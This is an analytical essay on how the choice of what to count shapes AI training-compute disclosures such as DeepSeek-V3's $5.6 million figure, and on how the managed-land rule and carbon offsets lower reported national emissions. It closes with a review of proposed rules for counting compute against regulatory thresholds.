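# How the choice of what to count can make AI compute disclosures understate development effort

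## What a compute figure counts and what it leaves out

Compute is the amount of calculation that computer chips do. Developers usually report the compute used to build an AI model in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication, or convert it into chip-hours or dollars. Governments now use these totals too. The European Union's AI Act, for example, puts extra duties on general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Every total depends on a reporting boundary, the rule for which activities to count. Two developers with identical projects can publish very different but accurate numbers if one counts only the last round of training and the other also counts everything that led up to it.

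The best-known case is DeepSeek-V3, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. In its technical report, DeepSeek put the cost of training at $5.576 million, which it calculated by multiplying 2.788 million hours of Nvidia H800 chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Data Center Dynamics pointed out that DeepSeek did not rent the servers and that it also made other training runs. DeepSeek discloses in the report that the figure covers the official training of V3 and excludes earlier research and trial experiments on architectures, algorithms and data.

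By late January 2025, commentators were repeating the figure without the caveat, comparing "6 million dollars" with the billions that American AI companies spend in total. Bank of America called the claim "misleading", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, because it left out research, experiments, architectures, algorithms and data. This criticism is a little unfair to DeepSeek, whose own report lists more or less the same exclusions.

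Dario Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, accepted the 6 million dollar figure but objected to the comparison. Amodei runs Anthropic, a competitor, and wrote the essay to defend American limits on chip sales to China, so he had a stake in the answer. He wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of the same period, cost "a few $10M's" to train. If "a few" means three, the like-for-like ratio is about five to one, not the hundreds to one of the popular version. For the company as a whole, he cited unconfirmed reports that DeepSeek owned 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, worth around a billion dollars. That many chips could supply V3's 2.788 million chip-hours in under three days. The figure was still disputed in November 2026, when Huxiu's *Deepseek，慌啥子嘛* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, described Silicon Valley podcasts on which speakers called the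 6 million dollars a misreading and put the real cost at possibly hundreds of millions.

### The stages of building a model

Developers do most of their exploring before the released model exists. Researchers train small models to compare designs and data mixtures, scale up the promising ones, and discard runs that go wrong. V3's figure omits these experiments. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* describes the run that produces the released model as the last step in a long and expensive process.

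Some developers also use compute to make synthetic data, which is training material that an AI model generates. In a related technique, distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) to imitate the outputs of another, usually larger, model (the teacher).

Pre-training comes next and is traditionally the largest stage. In it, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. Post-training is all later training of the same model. It includes fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts, a program or another model scores them, and the developer uses the scores to update the model. A model that helps train another in this way is an auxiliary model. One common kind is the reward model, which scores attempts that no simple rule can score.

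The final training run consists of the pre-training and post-training of the released model. Research and development compute is much broader. It covers all the compute a developer uses to build models, including experiments, failed runs and models it never releases, and excludes only the compute used to serve customers.

Pre-training took 2.664 million of the 2.788 million chip-hours in V3's final run. Extending the length of text the model can handle took another 119,000, and post-training took about 5,000. Other developers publish figures for different stages of training. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists V3's training cost of $5.576 million in the same column as $0.53 million for MiniMax-M1, a model from another Chinese company. The M1 figure covers only the reinforcement learning stage, which took three weeks on 512 chips, and is labeled that way. A reader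 who skims the column will still think M1 cost a tenth as much as V3.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

Outsiders can check a claim about a training run's compute because there are two separate ways to estimate it. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) call these the parameter-based and hardware-based approaches in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre.

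The parameter-based approach starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, which is two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, which is four more. V3 needs one refinement. It is a "mixture of experts" model with 671 billion parameters, of which only about 37 billion are active for any given token, and idle parameters do no arithmetic. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so:

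6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That figure is a third of the European threshold. Mistakenly using all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25, far above the threshold.

The hardware-based approach starts from the machines:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the job achieves. It is always well below one, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. For V3, chips × time is 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 1.0 × 10^10 chip-seconds. The research group Epoch AI puts the H800's peak at 1.5 × 10^15 eight-bit operations a second, assuming one particular version of the chip. At that speed, the chips would have done 1.5 × 10^25 operations. Dividing the parameter-based figure of 3.3 × 10^24 by that total gives a utilisation of about 22 per cent. Epoch calculates 23 per cent, using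 a run of 55 days.

A utilisation of 22 per cent is plausible, but it depends on the assumed peak. With a peak of 2 × 10^15, the same run comes out at 16 per cent. More importantly, solving for utilisation forces the two approaches to agree, so their agreement doesn't confirm either one. We can only judge whether 22 per cent looks reasonable. A real cross-check needs a utilisation that the developer measured during the run. Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators require both estimates, since a wide gap between them would point to an error or an omission.

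*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) provides a somewhat more independent check. It applies general formulas for training costs to a model of V3's size and gets 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to DeepSeek's 2.8 million. Unlike FLOP and chip-hours, a dollar figure depends on the price of computing, and the paper assumes a lower price than DeepSeek does. That explains most of the gap between its estimate of $2.9 million and DeepSeek's $5.6 million.

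So DeepSeek's arithmetic is sound, because a run of the kind it describes would take about the time it reports. But neither formula can show that the description is complete. Amodei noted that outsiders can verify the size of a published model but have to take the number of training tokens on trust. Calculations from the finished model's size and data also can't reveal experiments that DeepSeek ran earlier.

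### The tangle between V3 and R1

In January 2025 DeepSeek followed V3 with R1, a model it had trained through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Accounting for their compute depends on how the two models are related, which people often get backwards.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, use DeepSeek's V3 as their example of what narrow counting can hide. They write that DeepSeek produced V3 partly by distilling the more powerful R1, while the 6 million dollar figure for V3 leaves out the compute that went into R1. DeepSeek's technical report identifies the teacher as a model of the R1 series, but it cannot have been the released R1, because DeepSeek needed a completed V3 to make that model. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *DeepSeek-R1* that they built R1 on V3-Base, which is V3 as it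 stood after pre-training. They also had the finished V3 rewrite examples of reasoning for R1 to learn from, and they reused part of V3's fine-tuning data. The release list of DeepSeek (2025) fits this order, with a preview model, R1-Lite, on 20 November 2024, V3 on 26 December and R1 on 20 January 2025, though the dates alone would not prove it because a company can hold back a finished model.

An earlier, internal R1-type model supplied outputs for V3's post-training, and V3 then became the base for the released R1. The criticism still holds in amended form, because V3's published cost leaves out the training of that earlier model. Adding R1's published cost would not fill the gap, since the released R1 was built from V3. The earlier model directly influenced only V3's post-training. Guo and colleagues state that the pre-training text was ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic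 data deliberately included, though some of those pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

DeepSeek first published a cost for R1 in September 2025, when the journal *Nature* carried a peer-reviewed version of the paper. At the same two dollars an hour, the accounts for the two models look like this:

| Item | H800 chip-hours | Dollars |
|---|---|---|
| V3, official training run | 2,788,000 | 5,576,000 |
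| R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1 | 101,000 | 202,000 |
| Making fine-tuning data for R1 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| R1 itself | 41,000 | 82,000 |
| R1, published total | 147,000 | 294,000 |

R1's compute figure is broader than V3's in one way, because it includes R1-Zero, an auxiliary model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone and then used to generate R1's first examples. It leaves out V3 itself and preparatory trials with a 30-billion-parameter model on older A100 chips, which Guo and colleagues mention without giving hours. By DeepSeek's own accounting, the total cost of developing R1 from scratch is the sum of the R1 and V3 figures, about 5.9 million dollars.

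The hours DeepSeek published also indicate that some outside estimates were too high. Before DeepSeek released them, Erben and colleagues cited an estimate that post-training took about 20 per cent of R1's compute, and Epoch AI has put the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero at a fifth of the base model's pre-training. R1's 147,000 hours are about 5 per cent of V3's. Hours don't convert directly to FLOP, because a chip may run at a different utilisation when generating long answers than when pre-training, but that is unlikely to explain why the share measured in hours is only a quarter of the estimates.

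The press repeated with R1 what it had done with V3. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* mentions the $6 million for the base model, but its subheading says DeepSeek made the model "for $300,000". A Reuters report on CTV News put the $294,000 next to a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that "foundational model training" had cost his company much more than $100 million. The natural counterpart to that figure is the cost of training V3. ITPro's *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water on big tech's massive AI spending* went further and compared the $294,000 with Amodei's forecast that a future model could cost more than $100 billion to build.

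### Capability, effort and resources

Much of the confusion comes from using one number to represent three different things: the model's capability, the effort it took this particular developer to arrive at the model, and the resources consumed, such as chip time, electricity and money. Erben and colleagues give regulators more than one kind of reason to use training compute, since it tracks capability and, through its cost, also identifies the best-resourced companies. Those aims can require different boundaries on what is counted.

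DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million chip-hours looks about right as a measure of the resources that went into one training run. The figure understates DeepSeek's development effort, but the technical report doesn't give enough information to work out by how much. It is less clear how well the figure reflects the compute that contributed to V3's capability. Leaving out failed experiments matters little here, because they put nothing directly into the released model. But the teacher model's outputs did shape what V3 can do, and the figure leaves out the compute behind them.

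Even a complete compute figure can mislead readers about capability. Reinforcement learning raised R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. This stage used less than 4 per cent as many chip-hours as V3's training, so it added little to the total.

When a developer starts from somebody else's model, more compute goes into the new model's abilities than the developer itself used. DeepSeek fine-tuned several open models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on about 800,000 examples from the R1 project. Alibaba or Meta had already done most of the computing behind those models' abilities. A count of DeepSeek's effort should leave that compute out, but there is some reason to include it in a count meant to predict what the models can do.

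Even the choice of unit affects a compute figure. A developer with badly tuned software uses more chip-hours than a rival to perform the same number of operations. Its compute figure is therefore higher in chip-hours but not in FLOP, and the extra chip-hours don't improve the model.

### Where the figures appear

Developers choose what to count in voluntary technical reports such as DeepSeek's, whereas legislators decide what counts in legal notifications. The European rule sets a threshold in FLOP above which duties apply. It refers to cumulative training compute, the total across a model's stages of training, and the Commission's guidelines specify what belongs in that total. A provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold, which can be before training has finished, so the first figure a regulator sees may be a forecast.

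When developers don't publish compute figures, outside groups estimate them. Epoch AI counts pre-training and post-training but not other uses of compute, such as generating synthetic data, so anyone comparing its figures with a company's own total has to check that both cover the same uses.

Share prospectuses are a newer source and come closest to measuring effort, because investors want to know what a company spends as a whole. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending on research and development compute when they went public in early 2026, and Epoch AI found that final training runs made up a minority of that spending at both. DeepSeek may also go public. In August, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek's new AI model is by far the cheapest of well-known models* (2026) mentioned a possible share listing, and by November Huxiu cited reports that the company had hired a securities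 firm to prepare one in Shanghai. A prospectus could supply the company-wide figure that the V3 report was not meant to give.

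## How managed land and offsets flatter national emissions inventories

Governments have published greenhouse gas totals for much longer than AI developers have published compute figures, and researchers have measured how much those totals depend on what a country counts. Under the United Nations climate convention, each country compiles a national inventory of the greenhouse gases that human activity there emits or removes. Emissions from burning fuel are fairly easy to attribute to people. Land is harder, because a forest absorbs carbon dioxide (CO2) as it grows and releases it when it burns or rots, and it would do both with no people nearby. Countries therefore need a rule for how much of this uptake and release to report as human-caused, and the rule they use lets many of them report more carbon uptake than their own actions produced. Offsets, which are credits for emission cuts or carbon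 removal elsewhere, can lower a country's total further.

### The managed-land rule

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, writes the methods countries use for their inventories. It distinguishes three kinds of influence on the carbon in land. Direct human effects come from what people do to the land itself, such as felling, planting and clearing. Indirect human effects come from changes people have made to the wider environment. Extra CO2 in the air and nitrogen pollution make plants grow faster, and warming can lengthen the growing season. Natural effects include swings in the weather and the fires and storms that would happen anyway.

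In the early 2000s, governments asked the IPCC to help separate human-caused carbon flows on land from the rest. According to IPCC (2024), the report of an expert meeting on land emissions, a 2003 meeting concluded that scientists had no practical way to isolate the direct human effects. Survey crews measure the trees on a plot and again some years later to learn how much carbon the plot gained. They can't tell the cause from these measurements, because a trunk that thickened from extra CO2 looks the same as one that thickened because a forester cut down the trees around it.

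The panel settled on a proxy, which became part of its main guidelines in 2006. Each country declares some of its land to be managed, meaning that people intervene there for production, ecological or social purposes. It reports all carbon flows on that land as human-caused and none of the flows elsewhere. If people clear a wild forest, the land becomes managed at once, so a country can't hide deforestation by calling the forest unmanaged.

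The panel reasoned that direct effects occur only on managed land, that many indirect effects occur mostly there too, and that natural variations roughly cancel out over time. In 2009 another expert meeting reviewed the alternatives and found none developed well enough to replace the rule. Even if this reasoning is sound, a country with a large managed forest gets credit for growth it did nothing to bring about. Some of that growth comes from CO2 emitted around the world, including by the country itself.

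How much of the extra growth an inventory includes depends on how the country calculates changes in forest carbon. If it measures the carbon in its forests at two dates and subtracts, it captures all the change between them, whatever the cause. If it instead multiplies forest area by growth rates from a fixed table, it misses any increase in those rates since the table was compiled. Canada and Australia include the indirect effects only in part. Still, the IPCC report cites a 2018 analysis in which most developed countries, accounting for 87 per cent of the group's net forest flow, captured recent indirect effects partly or mostly.

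### Who draws the boundary

Each government decides where to draw the boundary between its managed and unmanaged land. Ogle, Domke and colleagues (2018), in *Delineating managed land for reporting national greenhouse gas emissions and removals*, reviewed what countries had reported to the UN and found that only 19 had divided their territory this way. Another 97 countries used guidance that calls for the division but did not report any information about it.

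Countries that separate managed from unmanaged land use quite different tests. Australia counts all its forests, grasslands and wetlands as managed. Several Canadian provinces end their managed forest at the northern limit of firefighting, and about a third of Canada's forest lies outside the managed area. The United States considers whether people can reach the land, among other things, and excludes about 8 per cent of its area as too remote. Canada also requires that a managed forest stay classified as managed unless someone converts the land to another use. Without such a rule, a government could take credit for the carbon a forest absorbed while it grew, then remove the forest from its inventory once it began to die.

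Brazil treats natural forest and grassland as managed once they lie inside a legally created conservation area or a demarcated Indigenous territory, so its managed area grows as it protects more land. *Protected Areas in Brazil* (Cantinho, Hernandez Linares and colleagues, 2021) found that these areas grew from 109 million hectares in 1994 to 252 million in 2016, about 30 per cent of the country. Brazil counts the carbon uptake of the intact vegetation inside them, which lowered the land sector's reported net emissions by 16 per cent between 2002 and 2010.

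Part of the carbon uptake that Brazil gained on paper by creating reserves was already happening, because the trees were absorbing carbon before the government protected them. Legal protection can still save forest that loggers or ranchers would otherwise have cleared, and Cantinho and colleagues don't suggest that Brazil created the reserves to improve its inventory.

Brazil could also have reported lower net emissions by counting more of its forest as managed. *Mind the gap* (Heinrich, House and colleagues, 2023) compared Brazil's inventory with satellite-based estimates of forest carbon for 2001 to 2020. When the satellite estimate included every forest in Brazil, it showed a net absorption of 0.2 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, while the inventory showed forests as a net source of 0.8 billion. Applying Brazil's own maps of managed land and some of its other assumptions changed the satellite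 estimate to a net source of 0.6 billion. One of those assumptions raises Brazil's reported net emissions, because it counts no further uptake in plantations and regrown forest once they are established.

In February 2021, Russia's environment ministry issued a directive to treat the country's unmanaged "reserve" forests like managed ones in its carbon accounts, according to Light (2021) in *Russia says its forests neutralize billions of tons of greenhouse gases*. The ministry said this alone could add almost half a billion tonnes to annual absorption, roughly a fifth of Russia's yearly emissions. The change doesn't seem to have reached the UN inventory. Russia traditionally classed 77 per cent of its forest as managed, and the IPCC report from 2024 still lists the other 23 per cent as unmanaged. The existing boundary is already loose, since Light reports that about 45 per cent of Russian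 forest lies in remote zones that count as managed even though the authorities can let fires there burn if nobody's life is at risk.

### The gap between inventories and global models

Climate scientists use a narrower definition when they estimate global emissions from land. They rely mainly on bookkeeping models, which start from records of clearing, harvesting and planting and apply fixed amounts of carbon for each type of vegetation. These models therefore leave out the extra growth that rising CO2 causes. The scientists count that growth in a separate "natural" sink, which they estimate with vegetation models that simulate how plants respond to CO2 and climate.

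Differing definitions explain most of the gap between the sum of all national inventories and the bookkeeping models' estimate of land-use emissions. In 2018 a team led by Giacomo Grassi, of the European Commission's research centre, put that gap at about 4 billion tonnes of CO2 a year. The team used vegetation models to estimate the part of the natural sink that countries would count as their own. Adding that part to the bookkeeping models' land-use figure removed about 3.2 billion tonnes of the gap.

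Grassi, Schwingshackl and colleagues (2023), in *Harmonising the land-use flux estimates of global models and national inventories*, repeated the exercise for 2000 to 2020 with inventory data from 185 countries. Three bookkeeping models gave average net emissions of 4.8 billion tonnes a year, while the inventories gave net removals of 1.9 billion:

4.8 − (−1.9) = 6.7 billion tonnes

Sixteen vegetation models put the environmental sink in countries' managed forests at 6.4 billion tonnes. Adding it to the bookkeeping result gives:

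4.8 − 6.4 = −1.6 billion tonnes

This is within 0.3 billion tonnes of the inventories, but the match is misleadingly close. Only 3.5 billion tonnes of the original gap was on forest land, where the 6.4 billion tonne correction applies. Another 2.4 billion came from deforestation, which the bookkeeping models put higher than countries do. The correction is therefore too large for forest land, and the excess makes up for the discrepancy in deforestation. Grassi and colleagues note that the corrected models often show a larger sink than the inventories, and they had to fill in a lot of missing data for developing countries. The difference in definitions is clearly the main cause of the gap, but 0.3 billion tonnes understates the other differences between the two sets of numbers.

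A study in *Nature* later that year gave a range of 4 to 7 billion tonnes, which the researchers explained in Carbon Brief's *Why resolving how land emissions are counted is critical* (2023). They used a simplified climate model, OSCAR, to estimate the indirect uptake on managed land now and in future scenarios. By their count, 67 countries report that their land absorbs carbon on balance when the bookkeeping models show it emitting, while only nine report net emissions where the models show absorption.

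The most recent estimate of the difference between national inventories and global models comes from a comment in *Nature Sustainability*, also led by Grassi. The University of Munich's notice about the comment, *Scientists highlight mismatch in land-use emissions estimates* (LMU, 2025), gives the figure as 7 billion tonnes, equal to 20 per cent of the world's CO2 emissions from fossil fuels. The later studies used fuller inventory data and updated models, so the rise from 4 to 7 billion tonnes since 2018 doesn't show that governments have been widening what they count.

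### What reconciling them does to climate targets

Scientists derive global benchmarks, such as the year by which CO2 emissions must reach net zero, from models that leave out the indirect uptake, but countries measure their progress with inventories that mostly include it. To make the two comparable, the *Nature* study subtracted the uptake on managed land from every year of each modelled pathway. This lowers the whole curve, so it crosses zero sooner.

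When pathways that hold warming to 1.5°C are adjusted to match how national inventories count land, net zero arrives one to five years earlier. The emissions cut needed by 2030 grows by 3 to 6 percentage points, and total CO2 emissions before net zero shrink by 15 to 18 per cent. The adjustment does not change what happens in the atmosphere. The researchers wrote in Carbon Brief that they had only moved flows from one side of the ledger to the other. Without this adjustment, countries would collectively appear closer to their goal than they are.

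The indirect uptake is also a poor basis for a target because it depends on CO2 continuing to build up in the air, so it weakens if the world cuts emissions. In about a quarter of the pathways, managed land becomes a net source of carbon by the end of the century. A country could then plant more trees and still report a shrinking sink.

### Offsets

To earn offset credits, a project developer estimates what emissions would have been without the project and receives one credit for each tonne by which actual emissions are lower. The buyer subtracts the credits from its own total. Light reported, for example, that a trial scheme on the Russian island of Sakhalin was meant to let polluters buy tracts of woodland for this purpose. A country that buys credits subtracts them when it measures its emissions against its climate target, which leaves its inventory unchanged.

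Nobody can observe the baseline, and a developer that sets it too high gets credits for cuts that never happened. In 2023 Thales West and colleagues tested 26 forest-protection projects in six countries in *Science*. They compared deforestation in each project with deforestation in a combination of similar unprotected places, weighted to match the project's past deforestation. Most projects had not significantly reduced deforestation. Among those with enough data to compare credits, only about 6 per cent of the expected credits matched a real reduction.

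In a 2024 paper in *Nature Communications*, Benedict Probst and colleagues pooled 14 studies covering 2,346 credited projects with 51 studies of similar measures that earned no credits. They estimated that less than 16 per cent of the projects' credits represented real emissions reductions. The share was 68 per cent for projects that destroyed HFC-23 (an industrial gas), 25 per cent for avoided deforestation and 11 per cent for efficient cookstoves, while Chinese wind farms showed no significant effect. The projects account for about a fifth of all credits issued up to then, and the rest may be better or worse.

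Even a real reduction can be counted twice. Suppose one government pays to plant trees on another country's managed land. The trees automatically lower the host country's inventory, because the host reports all emissions and removals on that land. The country that paid may also subtract the same tonnes from its own inventory.

Article 6 of the Paris Agreement addresses double counting through a "corresponding adjustment", for which governments agreed detailed rules in 2021. When the host country authorises a transfer, it adds the tonnes sold to its own emissions balance and the buyer subtracts them. Companies also voluntarily buy many credits that the host never authorised for transfer, and those sales trigger no adjustment. The adjustment also doesn't correct for credits that overstate emissions cuts. If a host sells ten credits that represent four tonnes of real cuts, it still has to add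 back ten tonnes, and must cut another six at home to stay where it was. This makes a strict target harder to meet, but a host with an easy target may still meet it without further cuts.

### An invented country

A hypothetical country emits 100 units a year and reports a forest sink of 30. Of that 30, 5 comes from its own planting and protection, and 25 comes from extra CO2 and other causes it doesn't control. The country also buys 10 credits, 4 of which are real.

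| Item | What the country reports | What its own efforts justify |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions | 100 | 100 |
| Forest sink | −30 | −5 |
| Purchased credits | −10 | −4 |
| Balance | 60 | 91 |

The land rule accounts for 25 of the 31 units between the two balances, and credits that don't represent real reductions account for the other 6. The example treats 4 of the 10 units of credits as real, a higher share than the 16 per cent average from Probst and colleagues. At 16 per cent, only 1.6 units would be real, and the country's efforts would justify a balance of 93.4.

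Now suppose the country cuts its emissions from 100 to 40 and changes nothing else. It reports a balance of zero and can call itself climate neutral, although counting only the results of its own efforts would give a balance of 31. According to the IPCC report, real countries could also appear neutral while still emitting a lot of fossil CO2.

Double counting becomes visible when the seller's reported emissions are added to the buyer's. Suppose that, leaving forests aside, the buyer emits 100 units and the seller emits 50, for a total of 150. The buyer reports 90 after using its 10 credits. If the seller makes no adjustment, it reports 50, and the combined total is 10 units too low. With the adjustment, the seller reports 60 and the total is correct, even though only 4 of the credits were real.

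### The case for the land rule

Defenders of the managed-land rule have good answers to much of this criticism. The rule is public, and even countries with few trained staff and little data can apply it. Outside experts review the inventories and look especially closely at how each country defines its managed land. Drawing the boundary too tightly also has risks, because a country can then miss carbon that its forests are losing. The IPCC report doesn't treat either the inventories' definition or the modellers' as superior, because the two groups designed them for different purposes.

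On this view, most of the harm comes from comparing a figure made under one convention with a benchmark made under the other. Suppose a global model sets a benchmark of 70 for the invented country this year, before any credits. The country's inventory balance before credits is 100 − 30 = 70, so it seems to be exactly on track. Under the model's definition, its balance is 100 − 5 = 95, which exceeds the benchmark by 25. Converting the benchmark to the inventory's convention gives 70 − 25 = 45, which the inventory balance of 70 also exceeds by 25.

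This defence is right about comparisons, but it doesn't fully justify net zero as a goal under inventory rules. Bringing CO2 emissions to net zero stops further CO2-driven warming only if the removals exclude indirect effects, as the IPCC report acknowledges, so a world that reached net zero only under inventory rules would keep warming.

Translating between satellite estimates and national inventories also requires published data. Heinrich and colleagues could bring their satellite estimate close to Brazil's inventory because Brazil makes its land maps freely available. They found no such maps for Indonesia or Malaysia, but they could see that Malaysia's inventory applied a growth rate to inland forests about eleven times the IPCC's default for old-growth forest in the region. A different definition of managed land can't explain that rate, and they judged the resulting removals implausible.

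Nor does the defence extend to bad offsets. If the reduction behind a credit never happened, no change of convention will make it appear.

### How far the parallel with compute goes

The comparison with AI compute is an inference. The climate studies document how land and offset rules affect national totals, and DeepSeek's technical report states what its figure leaves out, but none of these sources connects the two subjects.

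Countries and AI developers can both lower a headline number without saying anything false, but they move the boundary of what they count in opposite directions. A country widens it to include forest growth, which it subtracts from its emissions, while a developer narrows it to exclude experiments and failed runs. Because it can subtract forest growth, the invented country could report zero while emitting 40. A developer that counts only the final training run still has to report every operation in that run, so its figure can't fall to zero.

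The advice about comparisons also applies to AI compute. Comparing DeepSeek's $6 million with its rivals' total spending mixed two conventions, much as comparing an inventory with a modeller's benchmark does. Translating between conventions is harder for compute because a failed training run leaves nothing for outsiders to measure, whereas researchers can estimate a forest's carbon from satellite images without the government's cooperation. The nearest equivalent to Brazil's maps would be a list of the excluded runs with their chip-hours, which only the developer can supply.

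Offsets loosely resemble training a student model on another company's outputs. The developer benefits from compute that appears, if anywhere, in the other company's figures, much as a country that buys credits benefits from emissions cuts abroad. But the country subtracts the credits from its total, while the developer never adds the teacher model's compute. If two developers both counted that compute, the industry's total would be too high, whereas two countries claiming the same cut make their combined emissions too low. A compute equivalent of Article 6 of the Paris Agreement would have to settle which developer's compute counts toward the industry total, while still letting the other disclose that its model depends on it. Corporate emissions reports are a closer parallel for this than national inventories, because they list suppliers' emissions separately from a company's own.

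## The case for counting only the compute that built the final model

Some of the people who write rules for compute figures want a narrow count because of the purpose they have in mind for the figure. Regulators use compute thresholds to pick out models that may be capable enough to be dangerous, usually before anyone has tested them. On this view, the total should include only the calculations that shaped the model's parameters. A failed experiment may have taught the developer's staff a great deal, but it contributed nothing directly to the released model.

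*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes the threshold as an "initial filter". Crossing it should lead to reporting and testing, and the test results should determine which safeguards the developer needs. Compute correlates with how well a model predicts text, which correlates with capability, which correlates with risk. These correlations are loose, so the paper calls compute a very crude proxy. But developers can estimate compute easily before training starts, which matters more for a first filter than precision does.

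### Discarded work and repeated arithmetic

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium, advises developers in its 2024 *Issue Brief* to leave out any version or branch of a model that they try and then discard, because information from these branches is not "explicitly included" in the final model. Erben and colleagues also exclude discarded branches. They compare a developer's experiments to earlier research by other people, which informs every new model but which nobody adds to its compute total.

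The comparison is weaker than it looks because published research helps the whole field, while a company's private trials mostly help that company. Erben and colleagues note that, among the developers of recent reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared its training methods in detail. This difference in who benefits is a reason to count private experiments somewhere, perhaps in a total for the company, but it doesn't determine which model they should be counted toward.

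The Forum also excludes recomputation. Training software needs intermediate results from the model's prediction to work out how to adjust the parameters. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often throw some away and calculate them again. Repeating the whole prediction would raise the standard formula's six operations per parameter per token to eight, a third more. The extra operations use chip time and electricity, but the Forum leaves them out because they don't make the model more capable, which makes sense only if the total measures capability.

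The brief also keeps the calculation simple by counting each operation as one, whatever its numerical precision. Developers may use approximations that together change the total by less than 5 per cent, such as ignoring the small networks that choose which parts of a mixture-of-experts model to activate.

The brief also lets developers choose between two estimation methods, whose results can differ by far more than 5 per cent. The Forum's hardware-based method multiplies chip time by peak speed, without adjusting for utilisation. For DeepSeek-V3 that gives 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the European threshold, whereas the parameter-based method gives 3.3 × 10^24, well below it. The Forum considers the parameter-based method more precise and suggests the hardware-based one for initial screening, where an overestimate does little harm. But a hardware-based figure would be badly misleading if published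 next to another developer's parameter-based figure.

The Forum doesn't mention synthetic data, teacher-model training or rented machines, so two developers could follow its advice and still treat all three differently.

### Two questions for doubtful cases

Erben and colleagues offer a more general test. Developers start by counting all computation that contributes directly to changes in the deployed model's parameters. If they are unsure about a technique, they ask two questions:

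1. Does the computation directly update the final model's parameters?
2. Does it create inputs specific to this model, which depend on the model's current state?

The computation counts if either answer is yes. Pre-training and fine-tuning qualify under the first question. Reinforcement learning also qualifies under the second, because the model's current parameters generate its attempts. The games that a game-playing system plays against itself qualify for the same reason. Erben and colleagues make no exception for safety training, since developers can't easily separate it from training that adds capability.

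The study leaves out the compute used to generate most synthetic data, because that data could just as well train a different model and so counts under neither question. It compares such data to text written by people, and adds that an auditor would struggle to tell which parts of a dataset came from a model, let alone which model.

The test gives some odd results when applied to DeepSeek. V3 learned from the outputs of an earlier R1-type model, and if those outputs were ordinary text that another developer could have reused, the test excludes the compute behind them from V3's total. R1's total must include the pre-training of V3-Base, whose parameters R1 inherited, so it comes to at least 2.7 million chip-hours instead of the 147,000 that DeepSeek published. But the test excludes the 101,000 hours for R1-Zero, which DeepSeek included, because R1-Zero only supplied reusable examples.

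The second question is also hard to apply consistently, as the study's worked example shows. Tülu 405B is an open model from the research institute AllenAI. In one stage of its post-training, researchers collected answers from outside models and from Tülu itself, had another model grade them, and trained Tülu to prefer the better ones. Erben and colleagues treat all the answers as reusable data and exclude the compute that produced them, even though Tülu's own answers depended on its state at the time. They count the compute used for the training step and for calculating the probabilities that an earlier copy of Tülu assigned to each answer. Those probabilities are useless for training anything else.

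The choice hardly matters for Tülu, because the counted operations come to about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with 4 × 10^25 for the original model's training. In reinforcement learning, though, generating the answers can take a much larger share of the compute. A developer that saved the answers to a file before training on them could argue that they had become reusable data.

Erben and colleagues would also excuse developers from itemising operations that together use less than 20 per cent of training compute, unless the regulator asks about them. The 20 per cent comes from measurement error. Across 23 pairs of estimates, the hardware-based and parameter-based figures differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues recommend taking the geometric mean of the two, which is the square root of their product. When the estimates are 1.4 times apart, this mean differs from each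 by a factor of √1.4 ≈ 1.18, and they rounded the error up to 20 per cent. They think omissions smaller than this hardly matter when legislators set thresholds in powers of ten.

Leaving out compute always lowers the total, whereas measurement error can raise or lower it. A model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP would fall below the European threshold if its developer left out 15 per cent. The exemption could also easily cover the reinforcement learning that greatly improved R1-Zero's mathematics, because that stage used so few chip-hours. Erben and colleagues recognise that techniques that use little compute can matter for risk, so they let the regulator demand figures for any technique it is concerned about.

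### Models made from other models

The Forum and the European study disagree more sharply about models that developers assemble from existing ones, although neither adds up the compute of models that only work side by side, such as a chatbot and a separately trained safety filter. If a developer merges models by averaging their parameters, Erben and colleagues add the training compute of each and count any shared base once. They also add up the compute of separately trained text, image and sound models that a developer fuses into one.

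They make an exception when existing models become the starting point for a larger one, for instance as the experts in a mixture-of-experts model, and would then count only the component with the most compute. Ten models trained with 10^25 FLOP each would give a total of 10^25, not 10^26. The European threshold applies only above 10^25, so the components alone would not put the combined model over it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has a stricter rule. It would treat models that a developer combines and then trains together as a single model "with all the resulting computation", which seems to mean the full 10^26.

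Erben and colleagues argue that combining models in this way mostly pools abilities the models already have. They admit that a developer could hide compute by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones, but they have seen no sign that this would become common.

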